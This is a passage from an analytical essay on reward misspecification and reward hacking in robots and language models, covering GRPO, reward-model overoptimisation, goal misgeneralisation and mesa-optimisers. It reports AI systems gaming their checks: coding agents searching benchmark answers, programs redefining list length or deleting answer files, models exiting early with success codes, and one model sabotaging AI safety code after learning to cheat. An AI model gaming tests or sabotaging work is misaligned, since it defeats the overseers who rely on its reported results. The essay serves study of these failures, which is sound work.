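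The search started from a simplified version of the reward in CrowdNav++, a hand-designed system. The printed code gives 10 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 20 for a collision. At every other step, it awards twice the difference between the robot's previous distance from its starting point and the length of its last step. The goal's position does not affect this term. A robot that stands still 5 m from the start, in any direction, earns 10 points at every step, the same as for reaching the goal. If the printed code matches the program that ran, the search began with a badly misspecified reward and repaired it, since the final robots usually reached their goals.

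Zhao and colleagues compared the final reward with the original CrowdNav++ reward, using the same network and training procedure for both. In the randomised condition, the simulated people differed in size and speed and sometimes changed destination on the way.

| Measure | CrowdNav++, randomised | EvoNav, randomised | CrowdNav++, not randomised | EvoNav, not randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 89.35% | 93.22% | 94.03% | 95.61% |
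| Collisions | 7.88% | 4.47% | 4.88% | 4.01% |
| Timeouts | 2.77% | 2.31% | 1.09% | 0.38% |
| Path length | 21.31 m | 20.38 m | 22.51 m | 19.98 m |
| Intrusion time ratio | 4.18% | 7.71% | 3.06% | 8.89% |

In 500 randomised episodes, the evolved reward would prevent about 17 of 39 collisions. The search used 9.2 hours of GPU time, compared with 36 for CARD, another method in which a language model writes the reward.

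### Fewer collisions, more intrusion

The intrusion time ratio, in the last row of the table, worsens from 4.18 to 7.71 per cent, or from about 0.6 to 1.2 seconds on a 15-second trip. The measure comes from *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced CrowdNav++. It is the number of time steps at which the robot overlaps a place where some person will be within the next five steps, divided by the length of the episode. Zhao and colleagues describe the measure in terms of *predicted* future positions, but their figures for CrowdNav++ are the ones in the 2022 paper, so the two measures are probably the same.

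Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this increase. They illustrate one scene in which the CrowdNav++ robot intrudes on people and the evolved one keeps well away from them, but on average the evolved robot intrudes more. Rewards from *Eureka* and CARD also gave ratios above 7 per cent in both conditions, so the increase isn't unique to EvoNav.

A likely explanation is that the CrowdNav++ reward penalises this kind of intrusion. It takes away 10 points if the robot enters a place where a person is predicted to be one step later, 5 for two steps later, and so on, halving each time. Progress towards the goal earns 2 points per metre, so the largest penalty cancels 5 m of progress. Liu and colleagues attribute their robot's longer trips to this term, which discourages short but impolite routes. The rewards that Zhao and colleagues describe penalise closeness to people and detours from the direct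 route. They produced shorter paths, as a penalty on detours should. Neither paper tests whether a missing or weaker intrusion penalty caused the extra intrusion.

This trade-off is not by itself an exploit. The evolved robots arrive more often and hit fewer people, so they do better at the main task. But the old reward might be better for a hospital that also wants its robots to stay out of people's way. Liu and colleagues designed the simulated people never to react to the robot, so that it could not learn to force them to yield. In a real corridor, people probably would step aside, and the intrusion ratio is the best indication in the table of how often they would have to.

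EvoNav uses a language model to rank the final candidates on success, travel time, path length, intrusion and distance from people. This ranking determines how many intrusions a prevented collision is worth, but the paper gives no weights for the measures. In the line example, an engineer could find the mistake by changing c and recalculating the table, but a ranking without stated weights can't be checked that way. The measures also don't separate collisions from timeouts, so hitting someone lowers the success rate as much as running out of time.

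The stages that use less compute are useful only if rewards that do well in them also do well after full training. Zhao and colleagues support this with a plot in which the scores from the three stages have similar distributions. But stages with similar distributions can still rank rewards differently. For example, three rewards could score 90, 92 and 94 in one stage and 94, 92 and 90 in the next. This is a practical concern because Stage II trains its small policies with the A2C algorithm while Stage III uses PPO, and Booth and colleagues found that rankings can change almost completely between learning set-ups. Their grid world was much simpler than a crowd, so the same may not happen here, but rank correlations between stages would be better evidence than the plot.

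The reward from Stage I alone led to 90.11 per cent success, 0.76 points above CrowdNav++, a difference about the size of the reported margins of error. Adding Stage II raised success to 92.93 per cent. Stage III added only 0.29 points of success, but it cut collisions from 5.85 to 4.47 per cent, while timeouts rose from 1.35 to 2.31 per cent.

### Evolving the program without a reward

Some recent systems drop the inner learner and have a language model rewrite the robot's control program directly. Kumar's system does this after every trial, using images of what went wrong. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) evolves whole folders of control code for robot arms, and its best program succeeded in 490 of 700 trials on one set of manipulation tasks.

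There is no reward function left to design, but the search still uses an outer score to select programs. In *RHO*, this score is the benchmark's own shaped reward, which rewards partial progress with a number between 0 and 1 that the search averages over tasks. Flaws in this reward would therefore affect which programs survive, as they do in an ordinary genetic algorithm.

The agents that rewrite the code can also run programs and read files, so they can raise the score in a way that a list of sixteen weights could not. Elmaaroufi and colleagues report that in their first attempts the coding agents cheated by searching for answers in the benchmark. In response, the researchers isolated the agents, the simulated robots and the scoring program from one another.

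## Proxy gaming in trained AI systems

The coding agents that searched for the benchmark's answers in the *RHO* experiments were language models, which are themselves products of optimisation. After such a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further, adjusting its weights to raise a score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response. It may come from a model fitted to people's preferences, a fixed rule such as a set of software tests, or another language model acting as a judge. Each of these rewards is a proxy for what the developers want.

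### How a gradient strengthens an exploit

A genetic algorithm copies whole candidates. A policy-gradient method keeps a single policy and, after each batch of trials, shifts its weights slightly to make the actions in the better trials more probable. PPO, which trained the PyBullet walkers, works this way. A common version for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. In the form given in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a response with reward r gets the advantage

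A = (r − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a coding problem. Five pass the tests, but only two of these are correct. The other three print the expected outputs without computing them. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing program an advantage of 0.77 and each failing one an advantage of −1.29. Training therefore reinforces each exploit as strongly as each correct program. Because there are three exploits and only two correct programs, the exploit gets more reinforcement in total, and the next group will probably contain more of it.

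*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measured this kind of growth by running GRPO with a faulty checker on two starting models, each trained on a different mixture of examples. Each run was short, with 20 rounds of two prompts and eight responses per prompt, or 320 responses in all.

| Measure | First model, before | First model, after | Second model, before | Second model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
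| Answers the checker accepts | 69.5% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 98.8% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% | 31.2% | 0.5% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 56.2% | 97.8% | 61.2% | 99.5% |

All five runs with the first model moved in the same direction on all three measures. Roulette-wheel selection with the same checker would at first raise correctness to 44 per cent. Every accepted answer would have equal fitness, so the 30.5 per cent of answers that are accepted and correct and the 39 per cent that are accepted but wrong would fill the next generation in those proportions. Under GRPO, correctness almost disappeared, probably because all the responses come from one set of weights, so the more common accepted behaviour can displace the other.

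In both models, more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before GRPO began. The experiment therefore shows how quickly an existing exploit can become dominant, but provides little evidence about how often a rare one emerges during training.

### More capable learners and the same bad reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit a misspecified reward more. They wrote nine misspecified rewards for four simulated settings: traffic control, a pandemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They then varied the agents' capability, for example by changing their network size or training time, and recorded both proxy and true reward. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold.

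*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists three kinds of misspecification that also apply to robots. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions, as when the clearance weight favoured the parked robot. An ontological error uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea. A scope error measures the right quantity over only part of the situation.

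In one traffic setting, cars had to join a motorway from a slip road, and average speed was the proxy for the goal of short journeys. Larger networks learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that the motorway traffic could flow. For example, if one of ten cars stops on the slip road and the other nine drive at 25 m/s, the average speed is 22.5 m/s, although the stopped car never arrives. This is higher than the average if all ten merge and drive at 20 m/s.

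The results show that a reward can look sound with a weak learner and fail with a stronger one. An engineer who tests a fitness function on a small population could be misled in the same way. The researchers chose the nine rewards because they were flawed, so the results do not show how often engineers write such rewards.

### A reward fitted to human judgements

Few people could write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers often train a second network, the *reward model*, to score answers. According to Yang and colleagues, annotators compare pairs of answers, and the network usually learns from these comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model:

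probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. If annotators choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 73 per cent of the time, a well-fitted reward model will give the longer one an extra point. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers, although nobody wrote a term for length.

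To measure the damage from such errors, researchers need a reference more reliable than the reward model. In their 2022 study of overoptimisation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model for this instead of people. They had it label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the reference score rose and then fell.

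They plotted both scores against d, the square root of the *KL divergence* between the optimised model and the original. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. When the optimiser simply picked the response with the highest proxy score from n samples, the reference reward followed

R = d (α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The first term is the gain from following the proxy, and the second is the growing loss from its errors. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

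With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the reference reward peaks at d = 2. Picking the best of n responses gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The best of 10 therefore has a reference reward of 0.83, the best of 147 has 1.00, and the best of 10,000 has 0.81, a slightly lower reward than the best of 10 from a thousand times as many samples. Larger proxy models delayed or reduced the loss. But the reference was also a model, so the curves don't show errors it shared with the proxies.

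Later work has found the same pattern in other models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of image generation, reports that reward scores keep rising late in training while the pictures develop artefacts and oversaturated colours. The scores alone would look like progress, as they did for the flying robot in Tsukuba. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) demonstrates reward hacking in simple grid worlds adapted for language models. It argues that the problem is structural, and that better exploration or attribution of rewards to individual actions may not solve it.

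### Programs selected by their tests

In a third arrangement, a search generates programs, runs them and keeps those that score well, without training a policy on the score. GenProg, an early system of this kind, repaired faulty software by making random edits and selecting the versions that passed more tests. In their 2018 collection of anecdotes, Lehman, Clune and colleagues report that researchers gave GenProg a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has no items out of order.

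Suppose a sorting program is scored by the number of neighbouring pairs in its output that are in the wrong order, with fewer being better. A program that returns 1, 3, 2, 4 is one swap away from success, but it ranks below a program that discards its input and returns an empty list, which has no pairs to get wrong. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input would prevent this. Another GenProg experiment compared each program's output with a stored file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, and the comparison then gave a perfect score to that candidate and its peers.

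AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose edits to a program. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function that the system can't modify. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve over three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. The researchers gave each of them a 45-minute introduction, interviewed them after three or four weeks, and kept logs of their experiments and discussions. Two researchers independently coded the interviews and messages for recurring themes.

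Before a run, users could test their set-up using few resources, and a critique agent checked it for known patterns of reward hacking. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent caught common problems, but that hacks still often emerged during evolution. One user found that the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". If an evaluation function uses a list's length to count points, a list of ten points whose length has been redefined as 1,000 will score 1,000. Locking the evaluation function doesn't prevent this, because the candidate program supplies the list.

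GenProg could produce its empty list by deleting or rearranging code. Redefining a data type takes several coordinated changes, which random editing is unlikely to produce but a language model can write in one step. A more capable source of variation can therefore produce more of the exploits that a score allows, as well as more of the good solutions.

The mathematicians also found that some scores were too sparse to guide a search. One wanted to cover a set of points with as few hyperplanes as possible, and asked whether an arrangement of six hyperplanes that was close to five could score 5.1. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested rewarding five hyperplanes that cover almost all the points. The mathematician replied that solving 99 per cent of such a problem can be very different from solving all of it. With partial credit, the search could therefore keep refining arrangements that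 never become solutions.

Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking frequent but give no count. They also don't compare experiments with and without the critique agent, so their study can't show how many hacks the agent prevented. They acknowledge that evidence for the effectiveness of their tools is limited and that their participants had ample computing power. They studied only one system, built by the company they work for. Even so, they report hacks from everyday use, whereas Pan and colleagues deliberately introduced the faults they studied.

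### Whether the optimiser matters

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) claim in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned all the weights of language models with a simple evolution strategy that scored 30 noisy copies of the model in each iteration.

One test of reward hacking used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. Training used only two prompts, "Solve: 3 + 5 =" and a question about whether penguins can fly. For the first, the shortest correct answer is "8", so any single character, even a meaningless symbol, gets the maximum score of 0, while the correct sentence "The answer is 8" gets −14.

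Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times for 1,000 iterations and tested the models on eight other prompts, sampling 20 responses to each. GRPO used groups of 30 responses to match the evolution strategy's population. Some GRPO settings included a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model, but the evolution strategy did not. The size of the evolution strategy's random noise is σ.

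| Method | Setting | Conciseness reward | KL divergence | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
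| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

The printed reward can't exceed zero, so the researchers must have rescaled it for these averages. With no penalty or a small one, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. The averages leave out the runs that hacked the reward, and the table doesn't give their number, so the difference between GRPO and the evolution strategy is hard to judge. If each run of the evolution strategy had a one in four chance of hacking the reward, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance that none of the eight runs in the table did.

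Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO samples each token at random, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that scores well, while the evolution strategy adds noise to the weights of each copy of the model, which then always outputs its most probable token. The second is that an evolution strategy optimises a distribution of solutions. It maximises the average score of the noisy copies, so it favours an exploit only if models with similar weights also score well.

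A one-parameter example shows how this could work. Suppose the intended solution scores 0.9 over a wide range of settings, while an exploit scores 1 within 0.1 of one particular setting and 0 elsewhere nearby. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, only 8 per cent of copies centred on the exploit fall within that narrow range, so their average score is 0.08. The evolution strategy therefore favours the intended solution, whereas a search that keeps its single best candidate would choose the exploit for its higher peak score.

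Many of the exploits in robotics came from searches that kept the best individuals. For instance, the algorithm in the Wankelmut experiment copied its best genome unchanged into every new generation. But averaging over copies protects only against narrow exploits. If the exploit in the example covered three standard deviations on either side, its copies would average 0.997 and it would win.

The evolved PyBullet robots that stood still to collect the upright bonus seem to be an example of this. OpenAI-ES also averages over copies of the controller with noise added to their weights, but small weight changes probably leave a motionless robot motionless, so the exploit survives the averaging. The evolution strategy exploited this reward more than PPO did, the reverse of the conciseness result.

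In 2026, follow-up studies to the work of Qiu and colleagues looked at accuracy and forgetting rather than reward hacking. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of the evolution strategy, but GRPO did better in seven of eight combinations of model and task. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3 per cent accuracy for the evolution strategy and at most 14.8 for GRPO with a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. Abdi and colleagues got 53.0 for the evolution strategy and 56.4 for GRPO. They reported peak accuracy, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but GRPO's accuracy evidently depends a great deal on how researchers set it up. Its tendency to hack a reward may also depend on the setup.

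The low KL divergence in the conciseness test also does not hold generally. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model on several tasks in sequence. After the first task, the evolution strategy had shifted the model's outputs on that task less than GRPO, by 0.21 against 0.38. But when the evolution strategy then trained the model on mathematics, its answers to chemistry questions shifted by 0.62, against 0.01 with GRPO. The evolution strategy also moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues attribute most of this movement to a random walk in directions that barely affect the task.

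Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) reply in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* that the resulting loss of earlier skills is often temporary and can also happen with GRPO. Their paper shares several authors with Qiu's. Average accuracy on other tasks fell by 5.2 percentage points with a population of 30 and by 0.6 with 128, but rose by 0.3 with 256. This fits the random-walk account, because averaging over more copies cancels more of the noise.

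These results make it risky to judge reward hacking by how far training has moved a model's weights. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the direction of weight updates changed more in runs where the model hacked the reward than in runs where it didn't. That may be a useful sign within reinforcement learning, but an evolution strategy moves the weights much further even without reward hacking. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reaches a similar conclusion in theory, comparing changes to a model's weights, selection among its outputs and revision of its prompts, and arguing that distance alone isn't enough to rank how vulnerable these methods are. Which behaviour each method favours depends on where the score is faulty.

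A later poster by Qiu and colleagues still lists "less tendency to reward hacking" among the advantages of evolution strategies. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that one evolution strategy avoided one exploit that GRPO found when trained with little or no penalty. A stronger test would use several flawed rewards, with both narrow and broad exploits, and report how many runs ended in each exploit.

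### Cheating in current models

Reward hacking now affects the measurement of language models as well as their training. If a model can pass a test without doing the task, its measured ability depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as a pass. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

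Training on exploitable tasks can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where such tricks worked.

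At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing a coding task. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Further training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversation, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

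MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model the exploits and chose tasks on which they worked, so the 12 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary training has this effect. The result with changed instructions is harder to explain by the reward alone, because the same exploits earned the same reward under both sets of instructions.

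## How a written robot objective differs from what an AI system learns

The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues suggests that the reward does not determine everything a large model learns. A potential-field robot with two gains has much less to learn, and anyone who knows the gains and the room can calculate where the robot will stop. An evolved neural network such as the Khepera's lies somewhere between the two.

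| | Potential-field robot | Evolved neural controller | Large trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the objective | Fitness formula, outside the controller | Fitness formula, outside the controller | Tests, reward model or other grader, outside the model; the weights may also hold information about it |
| Use of the objective after optimisation | None, unless the search runs while the robot drives | None | None directly, but the model may predict what a grader would reward |
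| Adjustable numbers | 2 in the basic version | 16 in the Khepera, 143 in the larger Wankelmut network | Often billions |
| Predicting behaviour from the numbers | Often possible by hand | Possible by hand for the smallest networks, otherwise by simulation | Mostly a matter of running the model |
| Goal inside the system | Coordinates that the engineer typed in | Usually none that anyone can point to | Possible, but researchers have to infer it |

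Once a Khepera's controller has evolved, deleting the fitness formula would not change how the robot drives. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about trained models, whose actions no longer depend on the training objective once training ends. The robot of Padilla Castañeda and colleagues is an exception, because its genetic algorithm scores candidate positions while the robot drives.

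A potential-field robot moves by following a written function, the potential U, which is separate from the fitness formula and can conflict with it. With a clearance weight of 2, the robot with no attractive gain has the highest fitness, but its potential is flat at the starting point, so it has no slope to follow. An engineer can write out both functions and see the conflict. If a large model contains anything that plays the role of U, nobody wrote it, and it is somewhere among the model's weights.

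The number of parameters also limits how much an engineer can check. Trying ten values of each parameter takes 100 trials for two gains, but 10¹⁶ for the Khepera's sixteen weights, which would take over 300 years at a million trials a second. For a model with billions of weights, the search could never be finished. Reading the program can't always replace running it either. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result in computer science that the outcome of many programs can't be predicted without running them.

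### Tracing a failure when there are only two gains

Suppose the winning gains make a potential-field robot fail in some situation. If the tests left that situation out, the scores contained no information about it. If the tests included it, either the simulator computed it wrongly or the formula scored the failure too highly. The fault can hardly be anywhere else, because the engineer wrote the rest of the controller and the search could change only two numbers. Correcting the score, the simulator and the tests should therefore be enough, as long as good gains exist and the search finds them. No gains will take the basic robot round a wide box, for example, so correcting the score cannot fix that failure.

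This argument holds only if the tests cover every situation the robot will meet. In the 2 m corridor, with ten velocity updates a second, a repulsive gain of 2 removes 80 per cent of the robot's sideways error at each update, and the robot settles quickly in the middle. In a corridor 1.4 m wide, the repulsion from the walls is much stronger, and the same gain produces a correction 3.8 times the size of the error. The robot ends up 2.8 times as far from the centre line on the other side, then further still, until it hits a wall. This can happen even if the fitness formula ranked every run in the 2 m corridor correctly.

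Lehman treats situations not seen in training as a safety problem of their own, separate from reward hacking. For this robot, at least, the engineer can find the limit in advance. Khatib's formula gives a correction at each update, as a multiple of the error, of

0.2 × k_r × (3/w⁴ − 1/w³)

where w is half the corridor's width in metres and the walls repel within 2 m. The swings grow when this exceeds 2. With a gain of 2, that happens in any corridor narrower than about 1.63 m.

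The robot also fails in a limited way. It crashes or stops short of the goal, but it does not navigate competently to a different place, because the engineer entered the goal's coordinates and the evolutionary search did not change them.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A neural network that works from camera images or video-game screens usually has no coordinates to follow, so training has to shape both where it goes and how it gets there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can learn to move competently but pursue the wrong goal, even when the reward is correct. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that generates a new course of obstacles and enemies for each level. The agent starts on the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training,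 the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system trained on a correct objective competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, so correcting the reward can't help. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores nothing, whereas an exploit scores well on the objective, as the parked robot did with its 12 points.

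In every training level, an agent earned 10 points whether its goal was to reach the coin or the right-hand end, so the reward could not favour either goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. This supports fixing the tests, although here an engineer would have had to guess that the coin's position mattered.

Even "run to the end" was ambiguous. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agents ran on through it in all 114 cases. But the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, had its highest estimates just before the wall, so one reward had produced two different proxies in the same system.

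In another experiment, agents were trained to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so this result is a failure only if the designer wanted lines.

Evolved controllers that memorise a path, as some did in the Wankelmut experiment, fail differently from those that pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure in a small grid world by estimating the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some square rather than a device with fixed responses. The probability was above 0.99 for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that had memorised its moves and got stuck when the starting point changed.

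The same ambiguity arises outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system trained to predict whether code is correct, using examples that a human engineer has labelled without mistakes. The system may learn to predict correctness or to predict the engineer's label. Both predictors are perfectly accurate in training, but they give different answers for code written to fool the engineer.

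In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether it is possible to predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in mazes. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

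Nothing in training specified how the agents should choose between two objects. Yet their choices were orderly enough that one score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the other pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the training order could change the final preferences considerably. A model of how training shifts preferences, with only a few variables, predicted much of this from the training history alone.

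The goal an agent learns is not random, but it is hard to guess without data. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour, whereas the agents that chose the yellow gem had followed colour. Both sets of agents were small networks in simple mazes, and nobody has shown that a few variables would be enough to predict the goal a large language model learns.

What an agent learns also depends on the training criterion. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, which is in the top right corner in 99 per cent of mazes. A policy that always goes to that corner succeeds in 99 per cent of mazes. Another policy heads for the cheese itself but fails one time in twenty in any maze, so it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Training that maximises average reward therefore selects the corner policy. *Regret* is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward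 the policy gets. The corner policy's regret is 1 in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, while the cheese-seeking policy's expected regret is 0.05 in every maze. Training that minimises worst-case regret therefore selects the cheese-seeking policy.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary randomisation, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires. These methods also need some training mazes where the cheese is not in its usual place, because they can't measure regret in situations they never generate.

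*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and rating those results. Better predictions make the agent less likely to blunder, but they can also take it more efficiently towards the wrong result if its ratings are biased.

### Systems that search for themselves

An agent that runs to the end of every level may have that goal, but a simple habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system has been optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser because it does no searching itself, even though somebody searched through designs for one that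 keeps water in a bottle.

By this definition the basic potential-field robot is probably not an optimiser, since it only computes a slope and follows it. The robot that runs a genetic algorithm as it drives is an optimiser, but its programmers designed it that way. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with a network that becomes an optimiser during training because searching helps it earn reward. They call this a *mesa-optimiser*. The programmers do not choose its objective, and training only ensures that this objective led to good scores in the training environment.

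In the paper's example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. A planner that looks for red things would earn the same reward as one that looks for doors. In a room with blue doors and red furniture, the planner that looks for red things may plan skilful routes to the furniture. A network with fixed habits might also go to the furniture, but a planner could find routes that never appeared in training.

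The paper is conceptual and does not estimate how often such systems arise. One of its examples of a network that plans is TreeQN, whose designers built the planning in. Langosco and colleagues, who reported the CoinRun result, state that their work does not demonstrate a learned optimiser and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without one.

Much of the case rests on an analogy with biological evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and yet produced people who may decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and another reading is that humans pursue roughly what selection favoured. Natural selection has no fixed target. It favoured dark moths when soot covered English cities and light ones when the air cleared, and "fitness" is only a measure of how strongly it favours a trait at the time. It also favoured people who wanted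 sex and cared for their children, and most people still do both. On this reading, a training run that never changes its reward should do better than evolution did. But the reward in CoinRun never changed either, and a constant reward does not help if something else accompanies it in every training level.

### Does the reward become the goal?

One wrong goal a model might learn is reward itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimisers, meaning agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a person might train a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Computations about the button have not led to reward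 so far, so they are not strengthened. The robot may later work out what the button does and still have no inclination to press it.

Turner argues that training on reward need not favour reward optimisers, because it selects equally for whatever accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. The CoinRun agents fit this account well, and so do evolved robots. The Khepera's network received eight sensor readings but never its own score, so the score could shape the network's weights without the network responding to it.

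The essay limits its claim to policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, that learn without a model of the environment. But Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a training algorithm that does no planning might still produce a network that plans, so the claim is less secure than this restriction makes it seem.

Paul Christiano objects in the comments that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He thinks training would reveal this unless reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Suppose two models each solve 80 per cent of a set of coding problems, and faulty tests would accept a fake answer to one in twenty of the rest. The model that aims at the task scores 0.80 on average, while the model that aims at reward also fakes what it can't solve and scores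 0.81, a small difference that training can act on for a long time.

Steve Byrnes replies that the agent may settle on a goal before it encounters such cases. If reward and task completion agree in its early experience, task completion may become its goal, and once it understands its own situation it may avoid experiences that would change that goal. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. The robot with the button comes to understand its situation late, whereas a language model has already read about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about them. Turner's essay does not analyse that case, and he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason.

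*Physics of RL*, a forum post from 2026, models when such thoughts might spread. On any one type of task, let p be the probability that the model reasons about reward, s its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it relies on habits specific to the task. Then

expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

Suppose a model reasons about reward with probability p and otherwise follows habits, and that it succeeds with probability s when it reasons about reward and l when it follows habits. Training can raise its expected reward, ps + (1 − p)l, by raising p or l. If training adjusts the log-odds of each in proportion to the effect on expected reward, the push on p is p(1 − p)(s − l) and the push on l is (1 − p) × l(1 − l). With p = 0.01, s = 0.8 and l = 0.3, these are about 0.005 and 0.21, so training mostly improves the model's habits. But if each habit helps on only one type of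 task while reasoning about reward carries over to all of them, the pushes on p add up across types. With 42 types of task, the combined push on p matches the push on each habit. If p starts at 0.001, matching it takes 420 types.

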